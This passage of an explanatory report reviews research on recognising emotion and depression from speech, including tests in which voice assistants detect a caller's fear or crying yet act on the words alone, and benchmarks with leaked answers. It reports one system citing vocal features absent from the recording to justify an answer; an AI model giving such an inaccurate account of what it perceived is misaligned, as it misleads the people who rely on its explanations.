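In another part of the contest, entrants predicted valence, activation and dominance on a scale. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* reports that the winning entry's CCCs were 0.68 for activation and 0.64 for valence, only slightly above the organisers' baseline of 0.64 and 0.62. By the formula used earlier for smartwatch scores, a CCC of 0.68 corresponds to guessing correctly about 74% of the time whether listeners rated a clip's activation above or below average.

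Reddy Naini and colleagues conclude that systems combining sound and words did best. The fourth-placed team's paper, *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), shows most clearly why. The team combined five models and reported an F1 score for each emotion on 2,608 held-out clips, with the same number of clips for every emotion.

| Emotion | Best sound-only model | Trained transcript-only model | All five models |
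|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Surprise | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Disgust | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Fear | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Contempt | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Models recognized happiness and anger better from the sound of speech, and fear, contempt and disgust better from the words. One likely reason fear was harder to recognize from sound is that it is rare in the training data, which had 29,243 neutral clips and 1,120 fearful ones. A model that works from sound has to learn what fear sounds like from those few examples, whereas a language model has already learned from ordinary text that "I thought he was going to kill me" is frightening.

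Neither the winning team nor Dutta and colleagues published a table showing which emotions their systems confused. The nearest evidence is Omidi and Hansen's plot of how their own model represented the clips internally. In it, disgust lay between sadness and anger, and surprise was spread between neutral, anger and happiness. A model is most likely to confuse emotions that lie close together, but a two-dimensional plot of such high-dimensional data is only suggestive.

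### A "fear" flag on ordinary speech

Each emotion made up an eighth of the challenge's clips. In the podcasts that Busso and colleagues did not filter for emotion, fear was listeners' most common label for 116 of 14,822 clips (0.8%). If a system had the same error rates on both sets, a larger share of its fear flags would be wrong on the podcasts.

Dutta and colleagues' combined system had an F1 of 0.26 for fear. Suppose that its precision and sensitivity were both 0.26. On the balanced clips, this implies that it wrongly flagged about 10.5% of the clips that were not fearful. If the same rates held on ordinary podcast speech, then

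positive predictive value = (0.26 × 0.008) / [(0.26 × 0.008) + (0.105 × 0.992)] ≈ 2%

About 49 of every 50 "fear" flags would be wrong, and the system would miss three quarters of the clips that listeners heard as fearful. A developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system would then miss even more fearful clips. Callers to an emergency line are afraid much more often than podcasters, so a larger share of the flags there would be correct.

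This calculation assumes that error rates stay the same across the two sets. In practice they change, and measured scores fall. Busso and colleagues trained a baseline model that scored a macro-F1 of 0.36 on the balanced test and 0.21 on the unfiltered podcasts. Its CCC for activation fell from 0.63 to 0.55.

### Results since the challenge

Dutta and colleagues finished training one of their five models after the deadline. The organisers then rescored the system, which reached 0.440. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) still lists this as the best result on the challenge test.

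Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues reported newer results on the same collection in *Audio System One Model* (October 2026). Their system compares a clip with written descriptions of each possible answer, so a user can ask about new emotions without retraining it. On 3,113 clips it scored a macro-F1 of 0.38 from sound alone. An earlier version that also received the transcript scored 0.40, as did a component of MEDUSA that they retrained. Their system's CCC was 0.67 for activation, 0.74 for valence and 0.58 for dominance.

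These clips came from the part of the collection that developers use to choose between models, which keeps the natural mix of emotions, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from the challenge. Still, several teams using different methods have scored near 0.4. Bellver-Soler and colleagues also tested six general speech-capable language models without further training, and the best scored 0.31, relying mostly on the words. All six were openly available and had fewer than nine billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger commercial systems of late 2026.

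If listeners' disagreement is a large part of why scores are low, better models will not help much, because they will be predicting the outcome of close votes. With five votes per clip, a single listener can change the "correct" answer on many clips. Collecting more votes would help show how much of the remaining error comes from the software.

### What speakers say they felt

All of these scores measure agreement with listeners. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, at the University of Michigan, tested whether models whose predictions match listeners' labels also match speakers' own labels. They trained models only on the podcast collection's listener ratings, then tested them on two other collections that have labels from both listeners and speakers.

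One was MuSE, in which students talked on their own in response to emotional prompts. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) reports that researchers recorded 28 college students in both stressed and unstressed conditions. The 273 monologues average about two minutes, and speakers rated their own valence and activation right after each one. The other was IEMOCAP, from which El-Tawil and colleagues used the 2,411 acted clips that came with speakers' self-ratings.

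The researchers trained one model on sound (WavLM) and two on transcripts. They also tested large language models that were given the transcripts without special training. The table shows results on the student monologues. The last column treats each CCC as a correlation and gives the approximate chance of guessing correctly whether a rating is above or below average. Treating CCC this way slightly underestimates that chance if a model's scores are merely shifted or compressed.

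| What the model predicts | Compared with | CCC | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, from sound | Observers | 0.48 | 66% |
| Activation, from sound | Speakers | 0.03 | 51% |
| Valence, from a transcript | Observers | 0.64 | 72% |
| Valence, from a transcript | Speakers | 0.31 | 60% |

One model's activation predictions agreed moderately well with observers' ratings but almost not at all with how excited or calm the students said they felt. Of all the models tested, the best at predicting the students' own activation ratings reached a CCC of 0.13. It was a transcript model with extra training on IEMOCAP speakers' own ratings. For valence, the best model reached 0.34.

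One explanation is that the models were trained on short podcast clips, while the test used two-minute monologues. To test this, El-Tawil and colleagues cut the monologues into segments, ran the models on each and averaged the predictions. Agreement on activation predicted from sound was still about zero (−0.04).

Human observers also agreed poorly with speakers. Their ratings, averaged over each monologue, had a CCC with the speakers' own ratings of −0.18 for activation and 0.35 for valence. The best model did about as well on valence, with a CCC of 0.34. A model trained on listeners' labels learns to copy listeners, and here the listeners were poor judges of how the speakers felt, so a better encoder would not fix the problem.

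The activation result is still hard to interpret. Someone who has just talked for two minutes about an upsetting event might sound lively but feel drained, making the voice a poor guide to the feeling. Students may also use the scale differently. If one student's "calm" is another's "fairly excited", the CCC falls even when both become more agitated at the same moments. Comparing each speaker with their own average, as Siepe and colleagues did with smartwatches, would help separate these explanations.

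### Why the acted recordings looked better

On IEMOCAP, the same sound model had a CCC of 0.53 with speakers' own ratings of activation and 0.42 with their ratings of valence. Its agreement with observers was only slightly higher, at 0.61 and 0.45. A developer who tested only on IEMOCAP would conclude that training on listeners' ratings is a good way to predict what speakers feel.

Two likely reasons, discussed in the first section, are that the speakers were acting and that they rated themselves later while watching the recordings, as an observer would. A third is that they rated clips averaging four seconds, while the students gave one rating to two minutes of speech, during which their feelings may have changed. To separate these three effects, researchers would need a dataset in which the same people rate the same unscripted speech both at the time and later.

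The student recordings are much closer to how people talk to a voice assistant, so they are the better guide to what an assistant can infer.

### When the subject matters to the speaker

El-Tawil and colleagues found one condition under which models did well. Appraisal theory holds that emotions come from how a person evaluates an event, including whether it matters to them personally, so the researchers expected people to show more of what they feel when they talk about something significant in their own lives. They had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score each transcript's personal significance from 1 to 5, based partly on whether the event was real or hypothetical.

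The results for valence depended strongly on this score. For the most significant monologues, gpt-oss-20B's predictions had a CCC of 0.8 with speakers' own ratings, compared with 0.49 at the next level down. On IEMOCAP, the figures were 0.7 and 0.65. For monologues with a score of 1 or 2, the CCC was near zero. The researchers did not report this analysis for activation because predictions of activation were unreliable throughout.

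If this holds up, an assistant might judge fairly well whether a user describing a bereavement feels good or bad, but it should not try with a user asking about train times. A CCC of 0.8 corresponds to guessing correctly about 80% of the time whether the speaker's feelings were more or less pleasant than average.

This result calls for caution, though, because the same language model scored the significance and made the best predictions. It may have given high scores to monologues in which speakers stated their feelings plainly, which makes valence easy to read from the words. The researchers checked a random 10% of the scores for obvious errors, but say future work should use expert judgements. Some of the five significance levels also contain few of the 273 monologues.

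The spread of the ratings could also matter, because people probably feel very good or very bad about significant events and fairly neutral about trivial ones. Suppose that a model's predictions equal the speaker's rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The CCC is 0.67 if the ratings also have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.89 if theirs is 2, even though the errors are the same. El-Tawil and colleagues report that significance had almost no correlation with valence (0.01 for the students). But the correlation would also be close to zero if significant events were a mixture of very good and very bad ones, so it doesn't rule out a wider spread of ratings for those events.

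The evidence is also narrow. As far as El-Tawil and colleagues know, only these two collections of speech recordings include speakers' own ratings on scales such as valence and activation. One has 28 students and the other ten actors. Nobody has run this kind of test on people calling a bank, a doctor or an emergency line.

### Other measurements of the gap

El-Tawil and colleagues cite earlier studies in which speakers and observers consistently agreed less with each other than observers did among themselves. A 2009 study of spontaneous speech by Truong and colleagues also found that observers and speakers agreed more on valence than on activation. The activation result for the students is extreme, but these findings make it less surprising.

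The gap also appears in writing. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) collected 2,148 customer-service conversations from 179 people. Participants typed messages to what they thought was a chatbot for an airline, online shop, travel agency or phone company, but a person wrote the replies and steered the conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Participants then labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and outside annotators also labelled the conversations.

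The participants' labels differed notably from the annotators'. The two matched best for neutral messages, gratitude and anger, which is mildly encouraging for a company that wants to detect angry customers. But the participants were acting out scenarios with no real refund at stake, so their feelings may have been weaker and harder to read than those of customers with genuine complaints.

Labat and colleagues studied only written material, so their results don't cover tone of voice. But the mismatch they found makes it less likely that the gap between speakers and observers in the Michigan results came only from misreading voices. If it did, the gap should mostly disappear in text. People seem to leave much of what they feel out of their words as well, and software that works from either voice or words will miss it unless it asks them.

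## Voice assistants that hear distress but follow the words

Voice assistants have to recognize emotions and then decide how to respond to them. In June 2026, Bartelds and colleagues tested the second step in four systems, using the crying caller from the first section and two other scenarios. The systems were OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and the Plus and Flash versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni.

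### Three calls in which the tone should change the decision

Each of the three scenarios has two versions, in which the speaker opens with the same words but in a different tone. In the emergency call, the caller says that everything is fine, either calmly or while crying. In the bank call, a fraud officer phones a customer about a transfer of $8,400, and the customer authorises it in a calm or a frightened voice. Fear can mean that someone is forcing the customer to pay, so the researchers expected the system to pass the case to a member of staff. In the third, a community centre phones to recruit volunteers for a food drive, and the person agrees either sincerely or sarcastically, in which case the system should not sign them up.

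After the opening line, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote the caller's lines and marked how each one should sound, but never put the emotion into words. The researchers ran each version five times on each system, for a total of 120 calls.

All four systems ended the call with the crying caller in all five runs, as they did with the calm one. All four also signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time, without remarking on the sarcasm. Three systems approved the frightened customer's transfer in every run, and GPT Realtime 2 approved it in four of five. In 119 of the 120 calls, the system did what the words alone called for.

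The dispatcher's instructions may have encouraged the systems to end the call by describing it as a short, routine callback, and the researchers did not test a version without that phrase. But the recruiter's instructions told the systems to listen for whether the caller's agreement matched their actual willingness, and the systems still signed up every sarcastic caller.

### Identifying the emotion when asked

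To test whether the systems could detect the emotion at all, the researchers played them the opening clips again and asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this speaker sound frightened?" They asked it 20 times for each clip. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus always answered yes for the emotional versions and never for the neutral ones. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also detected the emotion reliably and answered yes less often for the neutral versions.

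The words alone did not reveal the answer. A language model given only the transcripts never judged the caller distressed or frightened, and judged the volunteer sarcastic in 5 of 20 attempts.

Qwen3.5 Omni Flash was much worse at telling the clips apart. It called both the frightened and the calm bank customer frightened in all 20 attempts at each clip. It called the crying caller distressed every time, but it also called the calm caller distressed 15 times. It called the sincere clip sarcastic 20 times and the sarcastic clip sarcastic only 4 times. Yet it made almost the same decisions on the calls as the three systems that could tell the clips apart.

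One objection is that a yes-or-no question makes the task easier, because it names the emotion and gives the system nothing else to attend to. During the bank call, the system has to notice the fear unprompted while checking a payment. So the answers show that the information was available to three of the systems, but not that they noticed it during the call.

In the same tests, the words also misled the systems about speakers' accents and ages. Five voices with different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most one of 15 attempts per voice, and mostly named the country in the passage instead. It justified one of these answers by citing vocal features that were not in the recording, so a system's explanation of what it heard is poor evidence that it heard it. When older-sounding voices read lines written for a small child,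 GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 attempts, although its instructions were to go by the voice if the voice and the words conflicted. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave an adult's age in 19 of 40.

### What instructions changed

The researchers then repeated the calls with extra instructions. An "attend" instruction told the system to pay close attention to how the caller sounded as well as to the words. An "override" instruction added that the system should not act on the words alone if the tone suggested distress, pressure or insincerity.

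The bank call changed the most. The table shows how many of the five transfers each system stopped, first for the frightened customer and then for the calm one.

| System | Basic instructions | Attend | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 | 1 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 1 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 |

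Under the attend instruction, GPT Realtime 2 escalated three of five frightened transfers and three of five calm ones, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 40%. At those rates, an escalation would not help a bank employee tell whether the customer was frightened. The instruction seems to have made the system more cautious in general, but no better at distinguishing frightened customers from calm ones.

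With the override instruction, the four systems together stopped 15 of 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice and 4 of 20 requested in a calm one, a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80%. This was an improvement, but in a bank where one customer in a hundred is frightened, only about 4% of the stopped transfers would belong to frightened customers.

How well a system could identify fear did not predict how it would respond. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did not follow the attend instruction at all, but it stopped every transfer by a frightened customer under the override instruction. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash told one frightened customer that their tone sounded "very pressured", but it had also labeled the calm voice frightened in every attempt, so it may have been repeating the concern in its instructions.

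The instructions had almost no effect on the other two scenarios. The systems mentioned the crying caller's distress more often, especially under the override instruction, but still ended 39 of 40 calls across both instructions. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash Live declined to sign up the sarcastic volunteer, once under each instruction. It isn't clear why the same kind of instruction worked in the bank scenario but not in the dispatcher one.

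### How much the June test can show

Five runs are enough to establish the main result but not to compare systems. A system with a true escalation rate of one crying caller in five would still end all five calls without escalating about a third of the time. If all four systems had that rate, they would end all 20 calls that way only about 1% of the time, so it is safe to conclude that escalation was rare. GPT Realtime 2's result is less certain, with three frightened transfers escalated and three calm ones. A system that truly escalated 80% of frightened transfers and 40% of calm ones would show no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction, in about one test out of seven.

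The runs also repeated the same few recordings. Each version of a scenario had one opening clip, so the test provides little evidence of how the systems would treat a different crying person. The five listeners who checked the clips also sometimes heard emotion in the neutral versions.

The test covers only perceived emotion because the voices were synthetic. A speech synthesiser that follows a tag for crying produces crying as people conventionally imagine it, much as an actor does. The test cannot show how the systems would respond to a customer who tries to sound normal because a captor is standing beside them. If the systems ignore obvious fear, they are unlikely to act on disguised fear, so the results probably overstate how well they would handle such a call. However, real callers may give more clues in their words than GPT-5.5 was allowed to.

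### Models that follow the words even when told not to

An earlier study found a similar pattern in models that take in speech and answer in text. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) used 104 sentences whose words were angry, happy, sad or neutral. Three speech synthesisers produced each sentence in all four tones, making 1,248 clips. In three quarters of them the words and the tone disagreed, as when a cheerful voice says "I am sad". The researchers told four openly available models to judge each clip by tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words.

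When a sentence named an emotion, the models chose that emotion for 80% to 100% of clips, depending on the model and the synthesiser. Their answers matched the tone of voice on 25% to 29%. A model that always followed the words would score 25% on tone, because each sentence came in four tones and only one matched the words. Random guessing among the four emotions would give the same score.

The researchers summarised this with Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together:

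V = √(χ² / [n × (k − 1)])

Here χ² measures how far the answers differ from what chance would produce, n is the number of answers (4,978) and k is the number of emotions (four). V is 0 when two sets are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. V was 0.65 between the models' answers and the emotion in the words, and 0.08 between their answers and the emotion in the tone.

The tone in these clips was not always clear. Forty listeners identified it correctly 39% to 62% of the time on the synthetic clips, depending on the synthesiser, and 71% of the time on real recordings. But a conventional speech emotion recogniser, working from sound alone, matched the tone on about half the clips, roughly twice as often as the models did. The recogniser had an advantage because it was trained on speech from the same acted collection that the synthesisers imitated. Even so, its score shows that the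 clips contained usable information that the models missed.

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, found the same tendency in a newer set of six models, which followed the text 78% of the time when it conflicted with evidence from the voice. The conflicts included speaker identity and sarcasm as well as emotion. The models received the misleading text in writing alongside the recording, so the test is less like a phone call, where the words arrive only as sound.

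### Where the tone goes missing inside a model

Like the speech emotion recognisers in the previous section, these models start with an encoder. An adapter then passes the encoder's output to a language model, usually trained mostly on text, which produces the answer. If the answer is wrong about tone, the encoder may have lost the information, or the language model may have misinterpreted it or represented it correctly but given it too little weight.

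In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tried to distinguish between these possibilities in four open models. They used recordings in which speakers said the same or nearly the same words as a question or a statement, or with different acted emotions. To check the encoder, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the tone from the numbers inside the model. If the probe succeeds, the information is still there. For the later layers, they measured which answer the model's internal state favoured at each stage.

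They then measured how much of the available information reached the final answer, by comparing the model's performance on the recording with its performance on two written versions:

share recovered = (score with audio − score with transcript) / (score with transcript and written cue − score with transcript)

If a model identifies 30% of angry clips from the transcript alone, 50% from the recording, and 90% from the transcript plus a written description of the speaker's tone, the recording raises its identification rate by 20 percentage points. That is a third of the 60-point gain from the written description.

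The analysis covered 11 combinations of model and recordings, after excluding one that overlapped with a model's training data. In eight, the tone was clearly readable from the model's later layers, but in seven of those eight, the answer used only part of that information. When distinguishing questions from statements, three of the four models recovered 30% to 36% of the available range. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered none of it and answered "statement" for every recording, although its internal state separated the two kinds well.

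Some of the other combinations failed earlier. In Phi-4-multimodal, the encoder lost much of the emotion before the language model received it. Audio Flamingo 3 did better, recovering 92% of the range on one collection of acted emotion. It recovered only 43% on another collection, so the better result may not carry over to new recordings.

Peng and Nuchged also changed the models' internal states to see whether the unused information could affect the answer. They calculated the average difference between the states for, say, angry and neutral clips, and added it to the model's state while it processed a new clip. Adding enough of this difference raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni identified from 37% to 100%, but large additions also made it label some neutral clips as angry. Similarly, the attend instruction made GPT Realtime 2 more likely to escalate but no better at choosing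 whom to escalate. The experiment shows that the stored information is connected to the answer, but it does not provide a working fix.

Banerjee and colleagues traced the influence of the text in one model, Qwen2-Audio. A probe recovered the speaker's gender perfectly from the audio, but the text had about 18 times as much influence on the answer. When they blocked the model from attending to the misleading text while it wrote a free-form answer, it followed the text 38% of the time, down from 100%. Blocking the direct connection between the text and a multiple-choice answer had no effect. The probe did not cover emotion, so the evidence on that comes from Peng and Nuchged.

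All of this evidence comes from open models that answer in text. Researchers outside the companies can't examine the internals of GPT Realtime 2 or Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in this way, and Peng and Nuchged say it is an open question whether their account extends to systems that answer in speech. Their account does fit the behaviour of the three commercial systems that identified the emotion when asked. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash seems more likely to have lost or misread the information.

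### Benchmarks on which some systems use tone better

Benchmarks published since the summer of 2026 give a more mixed picture, partly because their tasks differ. The easiest tasks use neutral words, which cannot conflict with the tone. *SpeechSense* (Ma, Cui and King, 2026) tested models on 669 synthetic clips in which neutral sentences carried one of eight attitudes, such as confident, impatient or sarcastic. Models that received the audio consistently did better than models given only the text. This is a weak test, because the researchers had designed the text to reveal nothing about the attitude. They had also removed about 30% of the original clips after checking them with human listeners, so the remaining attitudes were probably easier to recognise than those in ordinary speech. Agreement among the listeners was still only moderate (kappa = 0.44).

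*EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge replies in emotional conversations. Models graded prepared replies to a speaker from 1 to 4 for emotional intelligence. GPT-4o-Audio, an older OpenAI model, gave the right grade 52.6% of the time, while a model the researchers trained for the task did so 83.8% of the time. This suggests that training can help a great deal. However, a model that grades replies well may not produce good ones, and the training data and most of the test came from the same kind of synthetic dialogue.

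Ayllon, Baird and colleagues at Hume AI (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, had people rate the spoken replies of 15 complete voice assistants. In one task, the user said yes while sounding hesitant, fearful or reluctant. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored highest, with 3.76 out of 5, followed by GPT Realtime 2 with 3.74. Both systems approved transfers for users who sounded frightened in the June test. The results are compatible, because a rater can find a reply considerate even if the system then does what the words asked. In the June test, instructions also changed what the systems said more than what they did.

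The same benchmark compared replies to a recording with replies to its transcript, to see whether sound helped. GPT Realtime 2 scored 0.17 points higher with the recording on each of two sets of scenarios, and the Gemini systems scored about the same either way. Of all 15 systems, 4 did better with sound and 10 did worse on one set, while 10 did better and 5 did worse on the other. Nine systems did better with sound on one set and worse on the other. Each set had only nine or ten scenarios, so many of these differences could be noise. Hume AI also sells voice products itself.

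The largest test of actions is VoxParity, which Mangla built and ran on 28 systems in September 2026. It has 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same while the sound changes, and with it the action that a written rule or professional practice requires. In one, a customer agrees to have their electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. To separate listening from good guessing, Mangla compared each system with a pipeline that transcribes the call and passes on only the text:

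gain from sound = (system's score on audio − its score on the transcript) − (pipeline's score on audio − its score on the transcript)

Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 had a gain clearly above zero, so some systems use sound in their decisions. The June test covered only four systems and could easily have missed this. But only one of the seven commercial real-time systems passed, an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 native-audio Live. Neither OpenAI system passed. This disagrees with Hume AI's ranking, in which OpenAI's system gained from sound and Google's did not, perhaps because one benchmark scores actions and the other scores replies. A company's newer releases did not reliably use sound more than its older ones.

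All 28 systems tended to follow the words rather than the sound. When they should have protected the caller because of the sound, they carried out the routine request 41% of the time on average. When nothing was wrong, they took protective action 12% of the time. The transcription pipeline's rates were 58% and 15%, so using sound reduced the first kind of error without removing the imbalance. About 20 volunteers who played the same calls as a game made the two errors at similar rates, 18% and 21%. They did not see the systems' rules, but they knew they were supposed to choose their move based on the voice.

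The systems followed the words more often when the distress was quiet. Mangla examined calls in which the four best systems had correctly identified the caller's state when asked separately. They still followed the words 6% of the time for acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, and 52% of the time for quieter states, such as confusion, resignation, slurred speech or tears over a debt. In one call, an elderly person with slurred speech says "I'm alright, dear". All four systems identified the slurring but recorded a routine check-in instead of arranging a welfare check. Similarly, in the June results, the override instruction worked for fear but failed for crying.

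Mangla chose the split between loud and quiet states after looking at the data, and nearly all the clips used a single synthetic voice. People rated only some of the clips. A Gemini model approved most of the others, but its judgments matched those of human listeners on only a third of the clips that both had judged. The split is plausible, but it needs testing on new recordings with many speakers.

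### Putting the tone into words

If a model has the information but gives it too little weight, writing it down should help, because these models handle text well. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated customer who wants something like a cheap flight but has three unmentioned needs. When the assistant suggests an option that misses one of the less important needs, the customer says something like "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. A good assistant would ask another question. The score is how often the assistant ends up with the best of 11 options, and the table gives the average for two open models.

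| What the model received | Best option chosen |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
| Transcript and sound | 15.1% |
| Transcript and an emotion label from separate software | 29.0% to 32.5% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgement of the tone | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct answer about the tone | 40.5% |

Adding the sound made almost no difference. But when the model had to write down whether the customer sounded satisfied before deciding what to do, it did nearly as well as when it was given the correct answer. In a separate test, one of the two models, Qwen2.5-Omni, told satisfied customers from unsatisfied ones 85% of the time, compared with 92% for human listeners.

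Some of this gain probably comes from general caution. In a smaller experiment, text-only models succeeded 35% of the time with no information about tone and 68% with the correct information. Telling the models every time that the customer was unsatisfied raised the rate from 35% to 53%, which is more than half of the improvement. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model would do better after making a written judgement from the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the voice.

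VoxParity gives similar evidence for more serious decisions. The four best systems used the caller's emotional delivery when their instructions included the relevant rule, but showed no detectable gain from it when the rule was missing. Mangla gave one of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the missing rules and a written description of how the caller sounded. On emotional calls that originally had no stated rule, its share of correct actions rose from 40% to 83%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the description came from the directions given to the speech synthesiser, and a deployed assistant would have to write its own. When Gemini 3.7 Flash did so, it often understated the emotion, for example by describing a sobbing caller as "stressed and weary", and its decisions barely improved.

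## Screening for depression and suicide risk from the voice

Researchers and companies also use the voice to look for depression, which lasts longer than the anger or fear in a single phone call. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least two weeks of symptoms. A depressed person may laugh during a recording, and someone in tears may feel fine the next day. The software must therefore detect a lasting change in how a person speaks, usually from one short recording.

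Depression is likely to affect the voice because it often slows movement and thinking, and speech depends on both. According to *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, depressed people tend to vary their pitch less, speak more slowly and with less energy, and pause for longer. Tiredness, anxiety and medication may have similar effects, though, and some people have always spoken slowly in a flat voice.

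Researchers label people as depressed or not using a questionnaire or a clinical interview, not listeners' judgments. The most common questionnaire is the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 27 counts as moderate to severe depression. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts. In an interview such as the SCID-5, a clinician works through the official diagnostic criteria. Most voice studies use questionnaires, so they test whether software can match self-reported symptoms.

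### Pooled accuracy across 105 studies

*Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) combined 105 studies published since 2013. Most studies tried several models, so the researchers took each study's highest and lowest reported values for each measure. The highest values averaged 84% for sensitivity and 83% for specificity, and the lowest averaged 63% and 60%.

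The higher sensitivity and specificity figures are probably too optimistic. A study's best sensitivity and best specificity could come from different models, so no single model necessarily achieved both. Picking the best of many models after seeing the results also favours those that did well by chance. Nearly half of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one area, and the smallest had only 14 participants.

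Software that analyzes words does about as well. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled 50 studies of spoken or written language and found an average accuracy of 80%. When depressed and non-depressed people counted equally, which was possible for 16 of the studies, average accuracy was 71%.

A third of the studies in the speech meta-analysis used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of recorded interviews with 189 Americans, 56 of whom scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. The interviewer was Ellie, an animated character controlled by a hidden person who chose from 191 prepared prompts. Some published models have scored above 0.90 on these interviews, but two kinds of data leakage can produce such scores. Leakage gives a model information about the right answers that it would not have with a new patient.

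### How the interviewer's questions gave the answer away

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained language models on only one side of each conversation. A model trained on the participants' answers reached a macro-F1 of 0.72, while the same kind of model trained on Ellie's questions reached 0.84. The researchers deliberately raised the score to 0.90 by combining a model of each side, which was then the highest score for any system using only text from these interviews.

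The leak comes from the second half of the interview, when Ellie asks about past mental health problems, including whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. If the participant says yes, Ellie asks follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". Participants with depression were more likely to get these follow-ups, so the model learned to detect the questions. A model trained on the second half of the interviews scored 0.84, as high as one trained on the whole text, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

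The model was therefore mostly detecting whether participants had told the interviewer, Ellie, about past treatment. This doesn't help with screening, which is meant to find people who don't yet know they are depressed. Those people would answer no when asked about past treatment, and Ellie would go on to another topic.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same problem in two other collections. In ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews, a model that read only the interviewer's questions scored 0.98, against 0.79 for one that read only the answers. They also tested models on 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews that they had not used to choose the models. The table gives macro-F1 scores; always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.41 on these interviews.

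| Model and interviews | Participant's answers only | Interviewer's questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, 35 interviews used to choose the model | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Longformer, 47 test interviews | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Graph network, 35 interviews used to choose the model | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Graph network, 47 test interviews | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Without Ellie's questions, the models scored 0.59 to 0.68 on new interviews, which is better than nothing but far below 0.90. The graph network fell from 0.85 to 0.59 for a different reason, which is that the researchers had kept whichever version did best on 35 interviews, only 12 of them with depressed people, and some of that success was luck. On the new interviews, the graph network still did slightly better with the interviewer's questions than with the answers, but Longformer did much worse with the questions, so the shortcut is not reliable even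 within one collection of interviews.

### Recognising the speaker instead of the illness

The second leak affects models that work from sound. As with the stress detectors described earlier, it occurs when researchers put segments of the same person's recording in both the training and test sets. Each participant has only one label, so a model that recognises the voice can repeat the label it learned in training.

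In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy on DAIC-WOZ changes when the people in the test data also appear in the training data. They kept the test segments and the amount of training data the same. One model classified 97.65% of segments correctly when the 38 test speakers also appeared in training, and 58.74% when they did not. About 70% of the participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would probably have scored higher than 58.74%. The model could also identify which of the 38 people was speaking 91% of the time.

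Even after the model was trained to ignore the speaker's identity, its accuracy was 95% on familiar speakers and 62% on new ones. The best result on new speakers, from a different model, was 70%. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) reports a similar gap for Mandarin. The F1 score was 0.63 when the data were split by speaker and 0.86 when they were split by segment, which can put the same speaker in both the training and test sets.

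The same weakness could affect a product that monitors patients over time. If its training data include a patient's recordings from a depressed period, it may keep flagging that patient as depressed after recovery because it recognises the voice. DAIC-WOZ can't show whether this happens, since each participant gave only one interview.

*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review of 66 studies, at least six of which used data from the same people for both training and testing. Another 16 did not describe their methods well enough for the reviewers to tell whether they had done the same.

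### Accuracy on new groups of people

Ishikawa and Duke also tested two published systems that keep training and test speakers separate and still score about 0.95 on their own collections. One, which reads transcripts of Chinese interviews, had a macro-F1 of 0.27 on MODMA, another Chinese collection. The other, which uses Italian speech and text, scored 0.24 on American interviews. The change of language partly explains the Italian system's failure, but the Chinese system was tested in the same language.

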